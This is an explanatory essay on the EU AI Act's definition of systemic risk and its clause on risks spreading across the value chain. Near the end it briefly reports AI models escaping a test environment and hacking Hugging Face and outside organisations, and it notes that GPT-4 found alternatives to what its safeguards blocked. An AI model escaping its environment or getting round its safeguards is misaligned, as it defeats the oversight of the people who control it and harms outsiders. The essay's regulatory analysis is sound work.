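# The value chain clause in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk

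## What does the EU AI Act regulate when it regulates general-purpose models?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules apply to finished products and their uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law distinguishes four levels of risk, banning some practices, such as social scoring, and treating others, such as software that sorts job applications, as high-risk. Chapter V separately covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies turn into products. It raises the question of whether the provider of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, should have foreseen harm that follows when another company builds on the model.

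What the Act regulates depends largely on how it defines systemic risk, because the provider's duty to assess and mitigate covers only risks of that kind. The definition, in Article 3(65), ends with the propagation clause, "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A value chain is the sequence of actors from the model's developer, through those who modify the model or build on it, to those who use the result.

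### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. This definition applies regardless of how the developer markets the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

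"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. There are exceptions both among models that meet these criteria and among those that don't.

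Article 3 defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". This gap is common. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, finding 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but 43 of models. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 was a model by that test, and ChatGPT, which ran on it in early 2023, was a system. The proposal has no legal force, but it is a workable way to read the Act.

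The line between a model and the application built on it can decide who answers for harm. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the behaviour. The Italian data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it objected to the personal data behind GPT-3.5 and suspended the ChatGPT service. By then the data may have been embedded in the model, where restrictions on the service could not reach it. Neither case arose under the AI Act, so they illustrate the problem but do not indicate how a European court would resolve it.

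### The actors along one value chain

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it in the EU. A second firm fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller dataset of chemistry papers. A software company builds the fine-tuned version into a laboratory assistant that can search the literature and place orders. A chemicals supplier offers the assistant on its website, still under the software company's brand, and a customer uses it to work out how to make a poison.

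The developer is the model's provider. Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

Article 3 does not define a role for a firm that fine-tunes another provider's model. The usual term for anyone other than the original provider who changes a model is "downstream modifier". In its FAQ, the European Commission interprets the Act to mean that such a firm becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Few fine-tuning projects use close to that much.

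The software company is a downstream provider, which Article 3(68) defines as a provider of an AI system that integrates a model. The definition applies even if the company made the model itself, so a developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both a model provider and a downstream provider. The chemicals supplier is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority.

Article 3 does not define end users, and the European Commission's text of the deployer definition excludes anyone using a system for a "personal non-professional activity". A customer who sets out to do harm may therefore have no role under the Act, though criminal law still applies to them.

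The example shows why foresight is difficult in practice. The developer may never have heard of the supplier, and it did not choose the chemistry papers or connect the ordering tool. But much of the assistant's ability came from the developer's model, and none of the later companies saw how that model was trained or what it could do before anyone added safeguards.

### The definition of systemic risk

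Article 3(65) sets several conditions for a systemic risk. It must first be a "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An unlikely harm can therefore still count as a serious risk if it would be severe enough.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the standard is relative, capabilities that counted as high-impact when the Act entered into force in 2024 may no longer qualify two years later.

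The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from "reach", or from "negative effects", either actual or "reasonably foreseeable", on any of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society at large. A risk can therefore meet this condition through reach alone, with no foreseeable harm of the listed kinds. Foreseeability appears nowhere else in the definition, which doesn't specify who must foresee the effects or how carefully they must look for them.

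The definition ends with the propagation clause. Article 3 defines neither "propagated" nor "value chain", so their meaning is open to interpretation. The plain-language description of systemic risks in an older set of European Commission questions and answers does not help much, because it omits the value chain. It describes them as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

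### From definition to duties

Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, has legal effect only through the provisions that use the term. Chapter V contains the rules for classifying models and the duties of their providers. Chapter IX gives the Commission powers to investigate systemic risks and to require providers to mitigate them.

Article 51 provides two routes by which a general-purpose AI model becomes a systemic-risk model. Under the first, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Because capabilities are difficult to compare, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the figure the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model. The Commission must amend the threshold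 when technical progress makes that necessary. Under the second route, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

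The duties come in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model falls under Article 53, which the European Commission summarises in its FAQ. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations;
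- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union. Providers that release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless it is a systemic-risk model. Even exempt providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

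The information for downstream providers is the only item on that list that is passed down the value chain. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the technical requirements for integration and details of the training data. In the example, the software company would learn from it what the model can and cannot do. Article 53 does not require the company to give the developer any information about the laboratory assistant.

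Article 55 adds the second tier of obligations, which applies only to systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level. As worded in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, these include risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. The word "use" matters most for the chemistry example, since most use takes place in systems built by someone other than the developer. The provision does not specify whose use it means, and much of the argument over foresight starts from this ambiguity.

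### The Guidelines, the Code and the Court

Two documents of July 2025 fill in the Act's general terms, and neither is law.

The Commission wrote the first, its Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models, after a public consultation in April and May of that year. The Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets terms such as "provider" and "placing on the market", and they introduce the thresholds of 10^23 FLOP and one third of training compute. They do not bind providers or courts, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page states that they "will guide enforcement", so a provider that departs from them can expect to have to defend its position. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

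The second document is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") contains the measures for systemic-risk models. A provider that signs can use the Code to help show compliance with Article 55. A provider that doesn't sign still has every duty in the Act. It must either follow a harmonised European standard or, under the second paragraph of Article 55, demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

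A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than the Code. Complying with a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means the provider is taken to meet the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Code creates no such presumption. The EU legislature confirmed this in recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A recital explains the reasons for a law and creates no rule of its own, but it is good evidence of how the legislature understood the law. Signing the Code therefore gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find that it does not.

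### The timetable and the 2026 Omnibus

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and the AI Office undertook to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

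The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began, through Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment did not change the definition of systemic risk. In Article 3, it changed only the meaning of "safety component" and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies. Articles 51 to 55 and their starting dates are also unchanged. The delays in the Omnibus concern high-risk AI systems, whose main requirements now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Analyses of the propagation clause written before July 2026 therefore still concern the current wording.

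Some neighbouring provisions did change. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code of practice by an implementing act. It now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. Article 25(4), which governs suppliers to makers of high-risk AI systems, now lists AI models among the things supplied. Supplier and maker must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches punishable by fine. This duty will start along with the other high-risk rules. It concerns cooperation with a known customer, which is narrower than anticipating what unknown customers might do.

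The European Union also changed who supervises AI systems in Article 75(1). The Commission already had sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose AI models. The AI Office now also has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. National authorities generally still supervise other systems, unless those systems form part of a very large online platform or search engine. In the chemistry example, the AI Office would supervise the developer's model, and a national authority would supervise the laboratory assistant.

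## What does it mean for a risk to spread across the value chain?

The word "that" in the propagation clause could refer to the risk itself, to the "significant impact on the Union market", or to the "negative effects" on health, safety and the other listed interests. Grammar doesn't settle which, because "that can be propagated" fits both singular and plural nouns.

### What has to be able to spread

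If "that" refers to the risk, the clause concerns what downstream products inherit from the model. In the chemistry example, the laboratory assistant and every other product that uses the model inherit its knowledge of toxic compounds. Each product therefore carries a probability of harm, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the definition this way. They find three cumulative elements: the risk must be significant for at least one of the listed interests, specific to high-impact capabilities, and prone to propagation at scale. Their quotation of the definition has an "and" before the propagation clause, which makes it parallel to "a risk that is specific". The official text has no "and" there, so the grammar supports their reading less firmly than their quotation suggests.

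Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code lists the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, and one of them is that the impact can spread at scale across the value chain. On this reading, the consequences must be able to pass along the chain, not just the dangerous ability that many products inherit. For example, if a serious flaw forces the developer to withdraw its model, the software company's assistant stops working, the chemicals supplier loses a service it sells through, and every other firm that depends on the model is disrupted too.

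Under that reading, it matters what counts as an impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues distinguish a narrow meaning, limited to commercial interests, from a broad one that includes fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the market. They prefer the broad meaning but concede that the wording is not conclusive. Under the narrow meaning, large-scale discrimination might spread through thousands of products without its market impact spreading, or at least without anyone being able to show that the impact had spread.

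Grammatically, the propagation clause most naturally describes the negative effects, because they are mentioned closest to it. On this reading, the harm itself would have to be able to spread. Malicious software that someone wrote with the model's help could do so by moving from one company's network to the next, but a single poisoning fits less easily. This reading also has an odd result. A risk can have a significant impact through either reach or negative effects, so if the clause describes only the effects, a risk that qualifies through reach doesn't have to be able to spread.

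One could defend that result by arguing that a model with wide reach is already in many products. But it would make what looks like a general condition apply only in some cases, and both the Code and Hacker and colleagues treat propagation as necessary every time. The choice between risk and impact will probably matter less often, since a dangerous ability that many products inherit can usually affect the market through them.

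A provider's argument from English word order would have limited force in any case, because the Act's official language versions are equally authentic. Where versions of an EU law diverge, the Court of Justice looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

### How "and" became "or"

Which noun the propagation clause describes would have mattered less under the original wording. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating draft of 6 December, already ended its definition with the clause. But it joined reach and harm with "and", so a risk had to affect the internal market significantly "due to its reach, and with" actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects. Since every systemic risk had to have negative effects, the clause applied to all of them, whichever noun it described.

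The negotiators reached political agreement two days later, and the definition did not change during the next weeks of technical work. It appears with the same "and" in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which sets out the compromise text as of 26 January. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February, according to NYU's *EU to Adopt Sweeping Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

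The wording had changed by the time Parliament voted on 13 March. The Council of the European Union's record of the adopted position reads "due to their reach, or due to" negative effects, and its definition matches the one now in force word for word. The corrigendum Parliament published on 16 April, which DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) describes as correcting errors of language and numbering, left the definition unchanged, including the "or".

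The change may have come from the lawyer-linguists, who check the drafting of EU laws and the consistency of their language versions. According to the January document, they still had to revise the text. Their revisions are not supposed to alter the substance of a law, but this change did, because the earlier text required both reach and negative effects, and reach alone is now enough. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that they made the change or that anyone meant to relax the test.

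A smaller accompanying edit changed "its reach" in the drafts to "their reach" in the final text. "Its reach" most naturally meant the reach of the risk, which is hard to tell apart from the risk's ability to spread. "Their reach" means the reach of the models or their capabilities. How many people and firms use a model is a separate question from whether a particular risk can pass through the products they use, so the propagation clause adds more to the definition after the edit.

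For this reason, commentary from the winter of 2023 to 2024 needs to be read with some care. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written shortly after the political agreement, explains that a risk must have actual or foreseeable negative effects to be systemic. This was accurate at the time, but it is too strict for the present text.

A provider who argued that the legislature never intended the "or" would probably fail, since Parliament voted on that word and it isn't ambiguous. The drafts are more useful for deciding what the propagation clause modifies, which is ambiguous. The clause was written for a definition in which it applied to every systemic risk. This favours reading it as still a general condition, attached to the risk or the impact rather than only to the effects.

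### "Can", "at scale" and "value chain"

The word "can" requires only that the spread be possible, not that it has happened or is likely. Likelihood still enters the definition through the word "risk", but there it means the probability of the harm, not of a particular route to it.

In the definition of systemic risk, "reasonably foreseeable" describes only the negative effects, so the way a risk spreads need not be foreseeable. Elsewhere in Article 3, as the European Commission reproduces it, the phrase does cover the conduct of others, since "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes uses that may result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. But that definition applies to AI systems, and the drafters did not use the same wording for the spread of risks from models. A provider therefore could not take a risk outside the definition merely by showing that nobody could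 have predicted which product would carry it.

If the clause required only that a risk can spread, it would exclude very little. By definition, a general-purpose AI model can be built into many other systems, and its flaws can go with it. So most of the clause's limiting effect has to come from the words "at scale".

The Act gives no number for "at scale" and doesn't specify what to count, which could be products, users, incidents or money lost. The political agreement, as Kutterer describes it, presumed that a model had a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. This comes closest to a measure of spread down the value chain, because business users are often the firms that build products. But the Commission uses it as a criterion for designating models, and it measures how widely a model is available, regardless of the risk.

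A sliding scale may suit the clause better than a fixed number. Kutterer describes a study of disinformation and the war in Ukraine, published by the Commission, that weighed how dangerous content was in its context against how many people were exposed to it. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to become systemic. If the same approach were applied to models, detailed help with a chemical weapon might count as spreading at scale through a handful of products, while an irritating factual error might not, even through thousands. But the study concerned online platforms, and Kutterer points out that model output, unlike platform content, is not directly open to the public. The Commission does not have to use the same method for models.

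Article 3 does not define "value chain", but it uses "supply chain" in defining a distributor and the withdrawal of an AI system, both of which concern how finished systems reach the market. The different term suggests that a value chain is wider and includes those who add to a model as well as those who pass it on. The Commission's original 2021 proposal also referred to the AI value chain, but in the passage Kutterer quotes, the term mainly meant the suppliers of software, data and pre-trained models to the maker of an AI system. Models were an upstream input in that passage, whereas the propagation clause concerns risk that starts with the model and spreads from it.

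It is unclear how far the clause extends at either end of the value chain. Many people use a frontier model through its developer's chatbot, with no other company in between. Even then, the chain has more than one link, because the developer is also a downstream provider. At the other end, the supplier's customer in the chemistry example has no role under the Act, but it would be strange to stop tracing the risk just before it reaches the person who does the harm.

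The word "propagated" is harder to apply when a downstream company supplies part of the danger itself, because something that spreads must begin somewhere. Kutterer notes that most of the risks in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 were already known from smaller models, but that one was newly observed: when connected to other systems, the model could find risky alternatives to what its own safeguards blocked. It is unclear whether that risk spread from the model or arose from combining it with those systems.

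The recitals suggest a broad reading. *Recital 110*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model" and that the model's access to tools influences them. A risk that becomes serious only when the model has a tool can therefore still belong to the model. Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, goes further and treats propagation as the potential of a risk to start in one application or sector and cause harm across interconnected systems. The analysis lists propagation as one of five factors, with market impact, societal impact, the two combined, and dependence on context. This is a sensible description of how harm spreads, but Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A danger originating wholly in one application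 would not meet that requirement.

### Down the chain and among users

Hacker and colleagues distinguish two directions of spread. A risk spreads vertically when it passes from a model into the services and applications that companies build with or on top of it. It spreads horizontally when it passes among users, as a false rumour does on a social network. They read the propagation clause as concerning vertical spread, whereas the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, concerns horizontal spread.

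The DSA also uses the term "systemic risk" but never defines it. It lists four groups of risk that the largest platforms and search engines must assess: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and a group that includes public health, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. These rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. The DSA's recitals refer to "rapid and wide" spread, and platforms must consider features that can drive it, such as the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

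The difference affects where to look for the risk. A regulator can judge horizontal spread by examining how many people use a single service and how quickly they pass material to one another. Vertical spread takes place across many companies, each of which may have few customers. A flaw could reach more people through 2,000 small products than through one large platform, though none of those products would come near 45 million users. It would also cross sectors that no single service covers, since the same model might draft medical letters in one product and screen job applicants in another.

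A risk can spread vertically and then horizontally. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, an AI model built into the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale. The model's ability passed vertically into a feature of the platform, and the platform could then spread the images horizontally. Someone assessing the model alone might have missed the risk added by the platform's reach, and someone assessing the platform might have treated the model as just another feature.

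Recital 118 of the AI Act partly addresses such hybrids. If a model is built into a very large platform or search engine that already manages its risks under the DSA, the model is presumed to meet the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Kutterer objects that this seems to assume the platform developed the model itself. If the platform bought the model from someone else, its assessment would cover only one of the many products that use it, while the model carried the same risk into all the others. Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if the DSA assessment examines how the model and the platform reinforce each other. Kutterer's objection seems more serious for the vertical kind of risk, because the propagation clause is about the whole value chain.

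### Contagion in finance

The term "systemic risk" came into EU law from finance, where it has meant something different. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with potentially serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. In the literature that Hacker and colleagues review, the typical case is a chain of failures. During the bank runs of the 1930s, local banks failed and brought down others. Schwarcz, writing after the crisis of 2008, described an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Kaufman and Scott emphasized the breakdown of an entire system rather than of its parts.

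In this kind of contagion, one bank's failure helps cause the next. If a bank cannot repay what it borrowed from a second bank, the second may be unable to repay a third. The third bank's only mistake may have been lending to the second. Vertical spread from an AI model works differently. If two products built on the same model give the same dangerous answer, both failed because of the model they share, and neither failure caused the other.

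A regulator can slow contagion between banks by limiting what each may lend to the others, or by rescuing one bank before its losses spread. Separating the chemistry assistant from other companies' products, however, would not fix a flaw they share. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to correct the flaw for every product at once, which no central bank can do for a banking system. But the developer cannot correct copies of the model that others have downloaded and run themselves.

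The contrast is not complete, because banks that hold the same bad assets also fail together without passing losses to one another, and AI systems that exchange instructions can pass errors along a chain much as banks pass on losses. The AI Act's drafters had chain reactions in mind too. The recital in the December 2023 compromise proposal mentions an event that could set one off and affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". But the propagation clause doesn't require anything like a system's collapse. A harm that many products repeat independently can satisfy the clause, even if the products and the market go on working.

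Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act from the opposite side. Research on finance, they argue, looks for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, whereas the Act ties it to the capabilities of individual models. Their own framework judges a risk by the scale of the harm, by whether it damages something collective, by whether it can be reversed, and by how far complexity makes it unpredictable. It then separates four levels at which such risks appear:

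- **Single model.** Many products and institutions rely on one model, so its errors recur throughout them. A biased language model might distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Several models.** Different models fail in similar or connected ways, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. In financial markets, this could lead many firms to buy or sell together.
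- **Model and platform.** A large platform amplifies what the model does or creates a feedback loop with it, as in the Grok case.
- **Model and institution.** A public authority or financial institution makes a model part of important decisions. A predictive policing system can carry old biases into decisions about where to send officers, for example.

The propagation clause fits the single-model level best, because the risk has one origin and spreads through one set of products. The clause can also cover the platform and institution levels when the platform or institution uses a systemic-risk model, but many predictive policing systems would fall outside it because they don't use one. Risks from several models are the hardest to fit under the clause. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, but each provider assesses its own, and errors that twenty models share spread through twenty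 value chains at once.

### One flaw in 2,000 products

An example shows how the first two levels differ. Suppose 2,000 products each send 50,000 requests a day to the same model, for a total of 100 million requests a day. If one request in a million triggers a flaw in the model, there will be about 100 failures a day across all the products.

An individual product maker, with 50,000 calls a day, would see one failure every 20 days on average, which it might blame on bad luck or its own software. The developer would see more than 36,000 failures a year if it could see them all. Vertical spread can therefore make a risk large in total but small everywhere someone might detect it.

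These failures spread at scale on most understandings of the phrase, but a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of "specific". It could mean that only the most advanced models pose that category of risk, which would exclude nearly everything, since older models already pose some risk of most kinds. It could mean that advanced models significantly raise the level of the risk. Or it could mean only that advanced models have the capability, even if lesser models have it too. They would welcome a more open test but conclude that the second meaning prevails under the present law. If so, a flaw that is just as common in older models is not a systemic risk, however many products repeat it, but a flaw that occasionally lets a user get expert help with a weapon may well be one if an older model could not have given that help.

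If the same 2,000 products were divided evenly among 20 models, and one of those models had the flaw, 100 products would use the flawed model. They would make 5 million calls a day, and there would be 5 failures instead of 100.

Diversity doesn't change the average number of failures from this flaw. If all the product makers had picked one of the 20 models at random, they would have had a 1 in 20 chance of picking the flawed one. The concentrated market therefore has a 5% chance of 100 failures a day and a 95% chance of none, which averages to the same 5 a day that the divided market can count on. Diversity cuts the harm by 95% only in comparison with a concentrated market that picked the flawed model. It is still a real gain for harms that society can absorb in small numbers but not in large ones, because it removes the chance of 100 failures a day.

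The gain depends on the models failing differently. If 12 of the 20 have the same flaw, there are 60 failures a day, and if all of them have it, there are 100, just as with a single model. Hacker and colleagues explain that this could happen because developers often use similar data and architectures, but they don't estimate how often it does. Most of GPT-4's listed risks were already known from its smaller predecessors, which shows that kinds of error persist from one model to the next. The calculation needs stronger evidence, such as a finding that two developers' models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

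Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Suppose every product in the single-model example did this, and the second model missed one error in a million, independently of the first. Across all 2,000 products, about one failure would get past both models every 10,000 days. If the second model shared the first's blind spot in half the cases, about 50 failures would get through every day. A product maker cannot tell which situation it is in just from having bought the two models from different companies.

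## Can a model escape the rules because its risks would not spread?

A provider might accept that its model is among the most capable in the world but argue that the model's risks could not spread, because the model has few customers or never leaves the company. If the propagation clause limits which models the Act regulates, that argument could exempt the provider from Article 55 entirely. The Act's wording does not quite rule out the argument, but the Commission's interpretation makes it harder to sustain.

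### Capabilities alone, or capabilities plus risk

On a capabilities-only reading, high-impact capabilities are enough to make a model a systemic-risk model. Article 51(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, provides that a model "shall be classified" as one if it meets "any of the following conditions". The first condition is having those capabilities, and it does not mention spread. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that because systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", a model with such capabilities should count as presenting those risks.

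Hacker and colleagues argue that the rules apply only if a model has the required capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, including the ability to spread. Otherwise, they reason, a frontier model would carry the full set of duties even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from posing a systemic risk.

Article 52(2) gives better support than the guardrails do to the argument that a model can escape the rules because its risks would not spread. It lets a provider argue that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", its model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics" and therefore should not be classified as a model with systemic risk. The requirement is that the model has high-impact capabilities, not just that it is presumed to have them because of its training compute. If those capabilities were always enough for classification,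 a provider that conceded them could not make this argument. "Systemic risks" here should also have the meaning given in Article 3(65), which includes the clause about propagation across the value chain.

But Article 52 also counts against making spread part of the test for every model, because the Commission does not have to establish that a model's risks can spread before the model is classified. The provider has to argue that they cannot when it notifies the Commission, and under Article 52(3) the model keeps its status if the provider fails to prove this. The text therefore best fits a middle position, in which high-impact capabilities classify a model by default and the propagation clause matters only when the provider tries to establish, as an exception, that the model poses no systemic risk.

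The exception is hard to use because a provider must show that its model presents no systemic risks, so it has to address every risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Even if the developer in the chemistry example proved that its model's help with hacking could not spread at scale, the model would still be a systemic-risk model as long as its help with poisons could.

### What the Commission accepts as a rebuttal

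The European Commission gives the propagation clause almost no role in classification. Paragraph 5 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the Union market, leaving out the clause. Paragraph 25 quotes the full definition but does not comment on the clause.

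Paragraphs 33 to 39, on contesting a classification, are mostly about capabilities. The Commission acknowledges that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions, but the argument it describes in detail is that a model lacks those capabilities. It asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It does not ask how many customers the model has or what they build with it. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

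Paragraph 40 covers providers that concede high-impact capabilities but deny systemic risk. The only argument it mentions is that existing or planned mitigations have removed the risk. The Commission rejects this, saying that such a model still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This rules out the guardrails example, and the Commission has the better argument, because if good safeguards took a model out of Article 55, its provider would no longer have a duty under that article to keep them working.

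Even a successful rebuttal has limited value. The provider must comply while the Commission considers its arguments, and if the Commission accepts them, the obligations stop applying only from the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, so an exemption based on a small customer base could end if the provider signs a large customer.

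As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any rebuttal decision, designation under the AI Act or delegated act changing the thresholds. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out procedures for model evaluations and fines, but not for classification. Some providers may still have contested their status without a published decision. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, and Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not its reasons for leaving a model off.

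### Few customers

A provider that argues its model's risks would not spread because it has few customers must first explain why the number of customers is one of the model's "specific characteristics", since it looks more like a fact about the provider's business. If the provider deliberately sells only to vetted customers, the Commission could also treat that restriction as a mitigation and reject the argument under paragraph 40.

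A model's risks can spread widely even if the developer has few customers. If 40 software companies build on a model and each has 500,000 users, the model reaches up to 20 million people. A developer would have the best case for escaping the rules if it supplied only a single research institute, under a contract that forbids the institute to build products. Even then, someone could steal the model and distribute it.

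Recital 111 offers some support to a provider arguing that its model's risks would not spread, because it allows the Commission, when setting thresholds, to consider the number of affected users and how a model reaches the market. But the only numerical threshold now in Article 51 is for training compute.

### Models used only in-house

For a model used only in-house, the question is whether the developer has placed it on the market at all. In paragraph 53 of the Guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU would therefore have placed it on the market. If the model wrote code for the developer's commercial products, the answer would depend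 on whether that work was "essential".

The Commission's interpretation is broad, since Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use. The Commission bases its examples on Recital 97, which also states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This statement weakens any argument that a model escapes the rules because it is used only internally, although recitals are not legally binding.

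It is less clear whether the rules cover testing before release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Yet the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout. This tension became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear how the Act applied to the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The question was still open in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked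 outside organisations.

The propagation clause could matter more for an escaped agent than for any commercial model. An escaped agent harms outsiders directly, without passing through a product or a customer, so its provider could argue that the risk did not spread "across the value chain". If the provider plans to release the model, the Commission can answer that the same ability could later pass into other companies' products. That answer is much weaker if the provider intends to keep the model to itself.

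### Designation for reach

A model without frontier capabilities can still become a systemic-risk model if the Commission decides under Article 51(1)(b) that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision. The first ones, set out in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The rest, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and, in the last two criteria, users. In an answer about AI agents, the European Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

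The two user criteria are the model's reach and its number of registered end-users. The presumption at 10,000 registered business users in the EU applies to reach, and the annex gives no figure for end-users.

Reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption about one criterion, but Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria, so the figure does not by itself make a model a systemic-risk model. It is also a poor measure of spread. The 2,000 product makers in the earlier example would fall far short of it, however many people used their products, while 10,000 firms that used a model only to draft internal emails would meet it.

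*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, proposes a better count. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, including through products built on it. Companies that give large numbers of people access to a model would report its monthly users, and the authority would add up the reports. This avoids counting a software company with a million users as one user, though it would count some people twice. It also leaves out people who are affected by a model's output but don't interact with the model, such as applicants rejected by a hiring tool.

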